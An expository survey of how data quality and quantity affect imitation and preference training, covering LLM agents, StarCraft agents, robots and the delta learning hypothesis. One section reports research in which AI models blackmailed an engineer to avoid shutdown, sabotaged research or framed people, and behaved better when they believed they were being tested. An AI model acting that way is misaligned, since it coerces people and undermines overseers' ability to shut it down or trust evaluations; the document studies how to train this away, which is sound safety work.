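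*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the teacher or the student was chosen at random to act, and the student's share of turns grew during training. The teacher supplied the right action at every turn, whoever had acted. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 11.2% of the problems before training, 22.9% after imitating the teacher's own successful runs and 27.3% after DAgger. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8% at the same stages. Ordinary imitation therefore provided around three quarters of the total gain for the smaller student and slightly less for the larger one.

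They also compared the students' word probabilities with the teacher's in situations the students had reached. With ordinary imitation, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then widened to 0.126 as the student trained on more of the teacher's runs. With DAgger, the gap stayed near 0.10. So extra examples from the expert's own situations can make an imitator slightly less like the expert elsewhere.

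### A model that declines to blackmail

A gap in coverage can affect a chat assistant's values as well as its skills. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put AI models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing harm. In one, a model learns from company emails that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Many models blackmailed the engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

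*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The main measure was the average rate of misaligned acts across three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations similar to the tests and collected the model's responses. A language-model judge removed every response in which the model gave in to temptation. Fine-tuning on the remaining transcripts, roughly 10,000 of them totalling 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model from Anthropic's regular training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such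 situations.

So many correct examples may have had so little effect because the model wrote them itself and already gave them a high probability. Suppose it misbehaved in 22% of the invented situations, as it did in the tests. Removing those responses leaves the 78% that it would have produced anyway, so training can reduce the average imitation loss by at most −log 0.78, or about 0.25 per transcript. Each transcript has around 3,000 tokens, so it provides almost no training signal for changing the model's behaviour.

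The next dataset used the same kind of situation but better responses. When generating these responses, the researchers added instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. The model declined to misbehave in both datasets, but in the new responses it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. In one response, it considered falsifying performance data, explained why that would be wrong, and decided to record its objections and raise them through proper channels.

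| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| Declining, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | **3 million** | **1%** |

In the last dataset, the model advises users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The model never faces that choice itself. In one example, a user is responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity. The rules require human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing fast automatic responses only for measures that are easy to reverse.

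Claude wrote the users' messages and then rewrote them to sound more realistic. It drafted each piece of advice with extra instructions, and a fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the draft to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the rewrite of the users' messages made little difference (the rate was 2%), but skipping the rewrite of the advice raised the rate to 19%.

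### How much of this was quality?

The advice data matched the effect of a dataset 28 times its size. The two datasets differ in their situations as well as their responses, so the factor of 28 doesn't measure the value of quality alone.

Two other comparisons come closer. Adding ethical reasoning lowered the rate from 15% to 3% in similar situations, and the researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Rewriting the advice lowered the rate from 19% to 1% with the same kinds of request. In the first comparison, every response had already passed a binary test, since the model had declined to misbehave, so the improvement came from differences in ranked quality among passing responses. The improvement in the second comparison didn't come from removing wrong answers either.

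Training on advice that had not gone through the final rewriting put the model in new situations, but the resulting rate of 19% was barely better than with no extra training. New situations therefore weren't enough without very good responses. However, these drafts had also come from a model with extra instructions, and a similar method had brought the rate down to 3% in situations close to the tests. Perhaps responses have to be better to have an effect when the training situations are further from the tests, or perhaps 3 million tokens of average responses were too few. Training on 30 million tokens of the unrewritten advice could help decide between these explanations.

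A model wrote all of these demonstrations. The researchers made good examples by giving Claude the constitution and a chance to revise, rather than by filtering a large collection for its best 3 million tokens, so they didn't discard any situations. The result doesn't show that quantity is unimportant, since almost tripling the data with ethical reasoning brought the rate from 3% down to 1%.

The low rates call for some caution because, in the original study, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using models whose base training came before the tests were published.

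*Conditional misalignment* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly, in a different setting. It studies models trained on undesirable examples under a prompt that called for such behaviour, a method meant to stop the behaviour from appearing without the prompt. It trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same responses with and without the reasoning that led to them. Under the original prompt, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The reasoning was a model's private working, while Kutasov and colleagues used only explanations that a user would see.

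### Habits from the base model

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but they now think the main cause was that safety training did not cover situations like the test. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools and acting by itself. They hypothesise that where examples give no guidance, a model falls back on habits from its base training. On this account, the base model had learned from a great deal of science fiction, so it continued the test as it would a dramatic story about an AI in danger.

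Several findings fit this explanation. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped a particular character and other names led the model away from it. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that such training had caused the problem. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to simple chat exercises that did not require them, and the model improved somewhat faster on the tests.

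They also tried to change the habits directly by training a base model on text about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuning it on general chat. With a large amount of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was designed for the blackmail scenario, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They varied only the text about AI and asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. With ordinary web text, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about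 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents, the same addition lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

The difference persisted after both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. This is good evidence that base training influences what a model does later, although picking one of two written options is easier than behaving well through a long task. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering can remove the sources of an unwanted habit, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead.

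### Why success near the examples did not spread

Training on situations close to the tests had a further drawback. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, states that this training could greatly reduce blackmail without improving results on a separate automated assessment of many other kinds of behaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better on an older version of that assessment than the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of situations like the tests.

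One possible explanation is the imitation loss. Suppose that in every training example, the model finds company emails that reveal a threat to it and a secret it could exploit, and it does nothing wrong. A narrow rule ("don't exploit secrets in emails") and a broad one ("don't harm people to reach a goal") would both give the right responses a high probability, so the loss can't favour the broad rule. A test built on the same pattern wouldn't show which rule the model had learned either. Examples about power grids, copyright disputes and other dilemmas can separate the two, because the narrow rule doesn't apply to them. Explaining why an action is wrong might also help, because the broad rule would then be part of the text that the model has to predict.

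Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one between experimental models. Still, it illustrates the risk Kutasov and colleagues describe, that training on situations close to a test makes the test worse at detecting a problem without fixing the problem.

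Similar results come from puzzles and arithmetic, where it is easier to change one thing at a time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on instructions with fixed wording did poorly when the wording changed. Varying the instructions during training largely solved this, much as varied requests had helped LIMA. Written-out reasoning helped models solve harder problems than any in their training data, such as Sokoban puzzles with larger grids and more boxes. Combining varied instructions with written-out reasoning worked best. The advice data also combined varied situations with explanations, so each may have contributed to its success.

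Examples that improve a model's reasoning can also make it less safe. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on long solutions checked for correctness. The models' reasoning improved even in fields that the examples didn't cover, whereas training on low-quality solutions made reasoning worse in all fields. But the models trained on the correct solutions also became less safe, and filtering for correct answers did not prevent this.

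## Weaker examples as a first stage of training

In a 2023 experiment with the computer game StarCraft II, agents that learned from only the best human games lost far more often than an agent that learned from a large mixed collection. The best games became useful once an agent had trained on the mixed collection. This is strong evidence against the last premise in the case for strict filtering, that agents can learn nothing from the discarded examples.

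### Four StarCraft players

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that neither can see in full. Its publisher, Blizzard, has released records of millions of games that people played online. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) used these records to train agents by imitation.

Each player has a skill rating from 0 to about 7,000, similar to a chess rating. Mathieu and colleagues kept only games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%, so even the weaker examples in this experiment came from fairly good players. Each game provided two episodes, one from each player's side. The researchers measured success by how often an agent beat "very hard", the strongest of the game's built-in opponents that doesn't rely on unfair advantages.

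| Main training | Episodes | Fine-tuning | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | None | | 84% |
| Rated above 6,000 | 64,894 | None | | 65% |
| Rated above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | None | | 51% |
| Rated above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | Rated above 6,200, wins only | 21,836 | **89%** |

The agent that learned only from the winners of top-rated games was about as good as the built-in opponent. The best agent trained first on the whole collection and then on an even smaller set of winning games, less than 1% of the total.

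Mathieu and colleagues had the resources to train only one agent per setting. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 19 and 33 points, but the 5-point gain from fine-tuning is less certain. When the agents played at a temperature of 0.8, the gain was 7 points (from 88% to 95%), and the fine-tuned agent also did better against a wider set of opponents. These tests make the measurement more reliable, but they don't rule out a lucky training run.

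Fine-tuning also added about one billion observations of training to the original ten billion. The extra training probably doesn't explain the gain, because agents of this type had stopped improving by ten billion observations.

### Why the best games alone did worst

The dataset covers ten maps, and each of the two players controls one of three alien races, which makes 90 combinations. The full collection has about 31,000 episodes per combination, compared with about 720 for the games rated above 6,000 and about 360 for the wins among them. An agent trained on the smallest set therefore had few examples of most situations and trained on each of them many times. Ten billion observations amount to about three passes through the full collection. If every agent trained for that long, the agent with the smallest set made more than 240 passes through it. With so much repetition, an agent can memorise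 particular games instead of learning how to play.

Mathieu and colleagues also trained agents on random samples of the full collection. A 10% sample worked nearly as well as the full collection, which was therefore much larger than necessary, but performance dropped significantly with smaller samples. The games rated above 6,000 make up only 2.3% of the collection, so there were probably too few of them, however good they were. Keeping the top 10% by rating, about 278,000 episodes, might have worked better than keeping everything, but the four results don't include that test.

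The top games may also have covered too few kinds of play. Blizzard matches players of similar skill, so experts mostly play other experts. Their games would rarely show how to respond to the odd or clumsy play of a built-in opponent.

Removing the losing side of each game gave worse results because it halved the data and barely improved its quality. A player rated above 6,000 who loses to an equally good opponent is still an excellent player to copy. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

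### Why the best games should come last

Training on the full collection can teach an agent the controls, the maps and common openings. Fine-tuning then only has to shift its choices towards those of the strongest players. The first stage lowers c in the trade-off formula, so a small set of excellent examples can be enough. Mathieu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate for fine-tuning, which made each adjustment smaller and the agent less likely to lose what it had learned.

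They did not report a test with the stages reversed, but there is reason to expect a poor result. The imitation loss always pulls a model towards its current training data, so an agent that finished with the mixed collection would drift back towards the mixture, and its early training on the best games would have little lasting effect.

The latest stage of training can influence a model strongly, which is why it makes sense to put the best examples last. The same influence can erase useful skills if the last stage is too narrow. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a simulated robot on 65 simple kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer, and it succeeded 41.5% of the time. They then trained it on 20 longer tasks without repeating the simple ones, and its success rate on the simple tasks fell to 13.9%. After two more stages, it was 10.6%.

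### Broad early training for robots

Language models normally go through the same two stages, and LIMA's thousand examples were enough only because its base model had already learned from a vast amount of text of uneven quality. The StarCraft agents that trained only on top games had no such earlier training.

Robot developers have also adopted this division, and Nasiriany and colleagues tested it under controlled conditions. They trained first on demonstrations of 300 tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, then on 50 target tasks in ten different kitchens. The early data did not cover 16 of the target tasks. The table shows the average success rate on the target tasks.

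| Demonstrations per target task | Target data only | Broad training, then target data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 15.1% |
| 50 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| 150 | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| 500 | 43.7% | **51.1%** |

A model trained first on broad data needed only about a third as many target demonstrations to reach the same success rate as one without that training. Training on the broad data alone gave a success rate of just 15.1%, but using it as a first stage raised the final result by 7 to 15 points.

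These early examples were less relevant than the target demonstrations, but people had recorded them with care, so they weren't necessarily worse. The broad training set included 1,615 hours of synthetic demonstrations, which a program had generated from human ones. Nasiriany and colleagues note that the synthetic demonstrations varied in quality. In a separate comparison, leaving them out improved the final result from 35.9% to 40.0% with 50 target demonstrations per task, and from 51.1% to 52.5% with 500.

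Quality may not be the whole explanation. The synthetic data covered only simple tasks, and with 50 target demonstrations the success rate on simple tasks was almost the same with the synthetic data (56.9%) as without it (57.0%). The difference came from tasks with several steps. On those that the early data did not cover, the rate was 22.7% with the synthetic data and 32.3% without it. The many added simple tasks may have outweighed the human demonstrations of longer ones. Either way, more early data can do harm, especially when few good examples follow it.

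Variety in the early data had a clearer benefit. With 50 target demonstrations per task, the success rate was 34.7% after early training on human demonstrations of 50 tasks and 40.0% after early training on 300 tasks.

Commercial robot models take the division much further. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) describes a model whose early training used no robot data, only more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore during ordinary activities. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task, such as folding boxes or packing phones. The model's average success rate on three tasks was 99%, compared with 64% for the company's previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without early training.

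The step from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for early training, because both versions used the GEN-0 design. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own attempts, so more early data can't explain all of the remaining improvement. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, success rates rose with the amount of early data when the later stage had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. Generalist says a newer version, GEN-1.5, can adapt to a task using minutes of data.

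The proportions are similar in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which combines 14,618 hours of robot data with up to 45,938 hours of first-person human video. Its developers adapted the model to a set of simulated tasks using 50 clean demonstrations per task, or 2,500 in total.

### A language model from 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection divided the training of its recent language model, Beam. Reflection first trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific text and other material. The pool held only 13.7 trillion different tokens, so some of the text was repeated. Training covered the code about 2.3 times on average but included only part of the non-English web text. Repeating a source mildly favours it without discarding the others.

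Reflection filtered its early data, but it did not apply one strict filter to everything. Commonly used quality rules for web pages would have removed between 80% and 88% of the technical web text that the company kept, which totalled about 1.8 trillion tokens. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject separately. Even at this scale, the developers had to choose between quality and quantity, and they found that a crude measure of quality could remove some of the most useful material.

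A middle stage then prepared the model for long documents and for tasks such as software engineering. The developers had noticed that training on long documents could weaken other abilities, so in the second half of this stage they took 35% of the mixture from earlier training material, which they considered a reasonable balance. This partly remedies the kind of forgetting that Nasiriany and colleagues measured.

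To train Beam as an agent, Reflection began with a short period of supervised fine-tuning. An earlier version of the model generated the demonstrations, and the company filtered them for correctness and quality. They were meant to teach the formats for replies and tool use and to "seed" reasoning behaviour. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. It selected nearly one million difficult, reliable tasks for this stage from a pool of several million.

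In this order, a few good demonstrations can provide a starting point for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a way of solving problems only if the model sometimes tries it. The demonstrations don't limit the model's performance as they would in pure imitation, because the model goes on to learn from its own successes. Beam's scores kept rising throughout reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning may therefore care less about whether the demonstrations are perfect than about whether they introduce useful habits.

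### Labelling examples by quality

Training in two stages still requires a quality cut-off for the second stage. An alternative is to label each example by quality, train on all of them at once, and ask for the highest quality when using the model.

In the earlier example of eight mediocre summaries and two excellent ones, ordinary imitation produces the excellent summary only 20% of the time. If each request carries a label for the quality of its summary, "mediocre" or "excellent", a model with the lowest possible loss always writes the summary that matches the label, so a user who asks for "excellent" always gets the excellent one. The mediocre examples can still help the model learn about the article and about summaries in general.

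All four StarCraft agents already used a label of this kind. During training, each agent received the rating of the player it was imitating, and during play the researchers set this rating to its highest value. The agent trained on the full collection was therefore not simply copying an average player. The four results don't show how much the label contributed, but training on a mixed collection might have compared less well without it.

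Mathieu and colleagues also tried labelling each episode as a win or a loss and giving the agent the "win" label during play. This made no difference, and the agent seemed not to use the label. One reason they give is that the result also depends on an unpredictable opponent. Another is that the method can't combine the good parts of different games, such as a strong opening from a game the player later lost.

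An agent might ignore such a label because it carries little information about any single decision. An episode in this dataset has about 1,250 recorded decisions and only one result. Suppose players choose a good move half the time, and it raises their chance of winning from 49% to 51%. The move then appears in 51% of winning episodes, so an agent imitating those episodes would play it 51% of the time instead of 50%. Using the label would reduce the imitation loss on that decision by only 0.0002. A label on the move itself would reduce the loss by 0.69, so the agent would be much more likely to learn to use it.

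### Labels that helped robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has had more success with labels that describe individual actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a second model to estimate how much longer a robot would need to complete its task, with a large penalty for expected failure. An action's advantage is the improvement in this estimate, after subtracting the time the action took:

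`advantage = expected time left before − time taken − expected time left after`

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and is expected to need 60 more seconds. If it spends 2 seconds on a good grasp and is then expected to need 50 more, the advantage is 60 − 2 − 50 = 8. If it spends the 2 seconds dropping the shirt and is then expected to need 75 more, the advantage is 60 − 2 − 75 = −17. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task are labelled "Advantage: positive", and the rest are labelled "Advantage: negative". A good grasp can therefore get a positive label in a failed attempt, and a fumble can get a negative one in a successful attempt, which largely avoids the weakness of the win label in StarCraft.

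The researchers trained the model on all the data, good and bad, and asked it for positive actions when they used it. Its early training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned it on demonstrations and collected several hundred of its own attempts per round, some with human corrections. On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, training on these attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

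The improvement came from new data as well as labels, so the effect of the labels alone is unclear. For a closer comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used the same data with a method that weights examples by advantage, similar to the graded weights described earlier. The weighted version had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. They note that weighting methods discard or nearly ignore much of the data, whereas a labelled example keeps its full influence.

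*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of whether labels make weaker examples useful. The researchers labelled demonstrations with human scores for overall quality from 1 to 5, mistakes marked by people, and episode length as a measure of speed. They then trained models on the top 30%, 50% and 80% of human laundry-folding demonstrations and on the full set, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without labels, adding weaker demonstrations could make the model worse.

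So the same weak demonstrations can help or harm, depending on whether the model can distinguish them from the good ones. This also helps to explain the StarCraft result. A robot folding laundry has no opponent, so its speed and mistakes are good evidence of how well the operator worked. The closest equivalent in StarCraft is the player's rating, which the agents already had, and a win against an equally skilled opponent added little information beyond that.

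Developers can also exaggerate the effect of a label. Amin and colleagues describe a formula that multiplies an action's ordinary probability by a ratio raised to a power β:

`new probability ∝ p(action) × (p(action, given a positive label) / p(action))^β`

Suppose a robot chooses a careful grasp 40% of the time without a label and 60% of the time with a positive label, and otherwise makes a hasty grasp. With β = 1, the formula gives the careful grasp a probability of 60%, the same as with the positive label. With β = 2, it rises to about 77%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can lead to aggressive movements, and they found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold for a positive label.

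A similar risk arises when a developer asks for a level of quality that few examples reach, because the model then has to infer such behaviour from little data. When Ai and colleagues use their model, they request a quality of 5 and no mistakes, but they set the episode length at the 15th percentile for the task rather than at the fastest speed on record. About one in seven training episodes matched or beat that pace.

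## Weaker examples as one side of a comparison

A model that trains on labelled examples still learns to reproduce the weaker ones, even if nobody asks for that kind of output. Training on a preference pair instead pushes the model away from the weaker example. In 2021, Askell and colleagues measured how much learning from such comparisons adds to imitation. Later experiments used pairs in which even the better response was worse than what the model could already write.

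### Seven model sizes and nine tasks

Askell and colleagues used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned one version of a model as an imitator and another as a preference model, then compared how well the two ranked responses.

| Task | The better response | Quality | Lead of preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | The one that human labelers chose | Ranked | Clear |
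| HellaSwag | The most sensible ending to a description | Ranked | Clear |
| Utilitarianism | The more pleasant of two scenarios | Ranked | Clear |
| Python functions | Code that passes its tests | Binary | Little or none |
| Lambada | The missing last word of a passage | Binary | Little or none |
| Four other ethics tests | The correct moral judgement | Binary | Little or none |

The summaries came from Stiennon and colleagues' data, split into 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. On the ranked tasks, the preference models' lead often grew with model size.

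For the code task, the researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, with tests that ran at least half of each function's lines. They kept the name and description of each function, deleted the code, and had models of up to 13 billion parameters write eight new versions each. They then paired versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. Because models wrote all the code, the preference model couldn't succeed just by telling human-written code from model-written code.

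For the final test, a model wrote 100 versions of each new function. The imitator ranked them by average log-probability and the preference model ranked them by score, and the researchers measured how often the top-ranked version passed. The two methods did about equally well. In some cases, the preference model's top choice did not improve steadily as the number of versions increased, which the researchers describe as a failure of robustness.

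### What copying leaves out

Suppose a bland summary turns up ten times as often as an excellent one, and wins half of its comparisons while the excellent one wins all of them. The bland summary is still five times as common among the winners, so a model trained to imitate the winners gives it five times the probability. A preference model also learns from the comparisons that the bland summary lost, so it scores the excellent one higher.

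Imitation works better for code that is graded only as pass or fail. A failing function is never preferred in a comparison, and all passing functions count as equally good, so favouring the common passing functions doesn't make an imitator's output worse.

The design of the ethics tests also made a tie likely. In the four binary tests, the response is only a label such as "true" or "false", so raising the probability of the right label lowers that of the wrong one. If an imitator divides all its probability between the two labels, its loss has the same form as the pair loss. These four ties are therefore weak evidence about binary quality in longer responses, where a model can make a right answer more probable without making a particular wrong answer much less probable.

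The tie on code may depend on plentiful data. Askell and colleagues mention experiments from the same period on maths problems, in which a model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones gained more from extra data than one trained to imitate right solutions. Those experiments used only thousands of problems, while the code models had already learned from millions of Python files. Wrong examples may therefore help even on binary tasks when correct ones are scarce.

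The imitators copied the winner of every pair, whatever its quality, so an imitator trained on strictly filtered examples might have narrowed the gap on summaries. The tests also measured how well the models ranked responses, not how well they wrote them. Askell and colleagues expected the two abilities to go together, reasoning that a model that has difficulty recognising a good outcome will also have difficulty producing one.

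### Learning from two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured what models write after learning from comparisons. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even if copying the better response would make it worse.

They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate preference model. DPO applies the pair loss to the writing model itself, and a response's score depends on how much more probable it has become since training began:

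`score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)`

The constant β controls how far the probabilities need to move. The version in these experiments also divides the logarithm by the length of the response. The loss falls whenever the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one, even if both are poor.

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from many language models, scored by GPT-4. Geng and colleagues removed the answers of every model that people on a public comparison site rated about as highly as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or higher. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers, using either imitation of the better answer in each pair or preference tuning on both. The table shows average scores on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

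| Model | Before training | After imitation | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | **59.0** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | **64.5** |

Preference tuning raised the larger model's average score by only 0.6 points, but that average was 8.4 points higher than when the model imitated the same answers. On a test of following precise instructions, imitation lowered the model's score from 78.2 to 59.9, while preference tuning raised it to 81.1.

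In another experiment, each pair contained a better answer from the larger model itself and a worse one from the 3-billion-parameter model, so the larger model never trained on an answer above its own level. Training on these pairs raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 62.7 when the model imitated its own answers, and to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the pairs. These differences are small, but all are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

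The largest experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. The original Tülu 3 preference pairs included answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models in the same family and always treated the larger model's answer as better. The table gives averages over eleven tests.

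| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the better answers | Score of Tülu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | **63.4** |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original pairs is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers reported the best of five training runs. But it is impressive that the size rule matched the original result without a judge or any large model. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average of 62.9.

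The averages hide Qwen 2.5 3B's advantage on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 63.1, about twice the Tülu model's 31.2, so the Tülu model's improvement to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The grade-school problems of GSM8K provide cleaner evidence. The two smallest Qwen models scored 66.2 and 39.2 on them, but their answers raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

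### Eighty-one bold sections

A comparison shows which direction is better but not how far to go. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple measure of quality, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways on responses with two, three or nine sections.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
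| Imitating responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Preferring 3 sections to 2 | **81.1** |
| Preferring 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairing 3 sections with 3 | 6.1 |

The model that learned to prefer three sections to two wrote 27 times as many sections as the better examples contained. In one response to a maths problem about a tour guide's route, the number of sections rose from 5 to 89. The model put nearly every word in bold, and parts of the text stopped making sense. This was a huge improvement by the researchers' measure, even though it ruined the answer for a reader.

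The overshoot follows from the loss. The imitation loss is lowest when the model's responses match the demonstrations, so further training should pull back a model that writes too many sections. The pair loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, though ever more slowly, so the pressure to add sections weakens but never reverses. A pair that compares three sections with two gives no evidence that eighty are too many. Imitation also overshot in this experiment, but by much less. The model trained on demonstrations with nine sections wrote almost 25.

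The same thing could happen with a feature that is useful in moderation. If labelers usually prefer a 60-word summary to a 40-word one because it includes an important fact, a model could learn to write 300 words. A larger β reduces this risk, because a smaller change in probabilities then produces the same score gap. Developers can also stop training early. In the Tülu 3 experiments, Geng and colleagues trained on each pair at most once, and using only some of the 264,806 pairs usually worked slightly better than using all of them.

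### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that a pair of weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a simple yes-or-no task. The setting resembles that of Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, where each 18° between a model's boundary and the true one adds 10 percentage points to the model's error rate.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, the better teacher 70% and the worse teacher 60%. On each example, training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. In each disagreement one teacher is right, and it is more often the better one.

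To describe the effect on the student, the proof represents each boundary by an arrow at right angles to it. Training moves the student's arrow in this direction:

`direction = better teacher's arrow − worse teacher's arrow`

The better teacher's arrow is 54° from the true one, and the worse teacher's is 72° from it. If each arrow has a length of 1, the difference between them has a component of cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.28 in the true direction. This component is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however weak both are. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In many dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so they do little damage at first. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student if training stops in time.

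The same geometry shows how large the improvement can be. The table gives the student's accuracy when there are very many dimensions and the student's errors are unrelated to the teachers'.

| Training | At the best stopping point | After endless training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the better teacher | 81.8% | 70% |
| Comparing teachers with unrelated errors | 80.2% | 57% |
| Comparing teachers with the same kind of error | **87.4%** | 85% |

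When the teachers' errors are unrelated, the comparison barely helps, and too much training leaves the student worse than both teachers. Briefly imitating the better teacher would help more, so this version of the theory doesn't explain why imitation harmed the Llama models. The comparison is much more useful when the worse teacher makes the same kind of error as the better one, but more often. Most of the error then cancels in the subtraction, and the better teacher is right in every disagreement.

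This may be a reason to pair models from the same family, since they probably share many weaknesses. It also helps explain how two poor answers can be informative. If one summary invents two facts and another invents one, copying either would teach a model to invent facts, but the difference between them points towards inventing none.

### How good the better answer has to be

To separate the size of the difference from the quality of the better answer, Geng and colleagues made all 21 pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's results improved as the average gap in score grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fitted the same pattern.

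The quality of the better answers mattered mainly when it was low. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than expected from the size of the gap, probably because the model was so much weaker than the student. Once the better answers came from a model about as good as the student, using stronger ones made little difference. Preference tuning with answers from the 3-billion-parameter model even worked better than imitating the 72-billion-parameter one. However, the student had already been fine-tuned on strong demonstrations, so it may have had little left to gain from imitation.

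A minimum level of quality makes sense because a pair of very weak examples may only teach a model to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. If one summary is gibberish and the other is a sentence copied from the article, the second is clearly better, but a model that already writes decent summaries learns little from the comparison.

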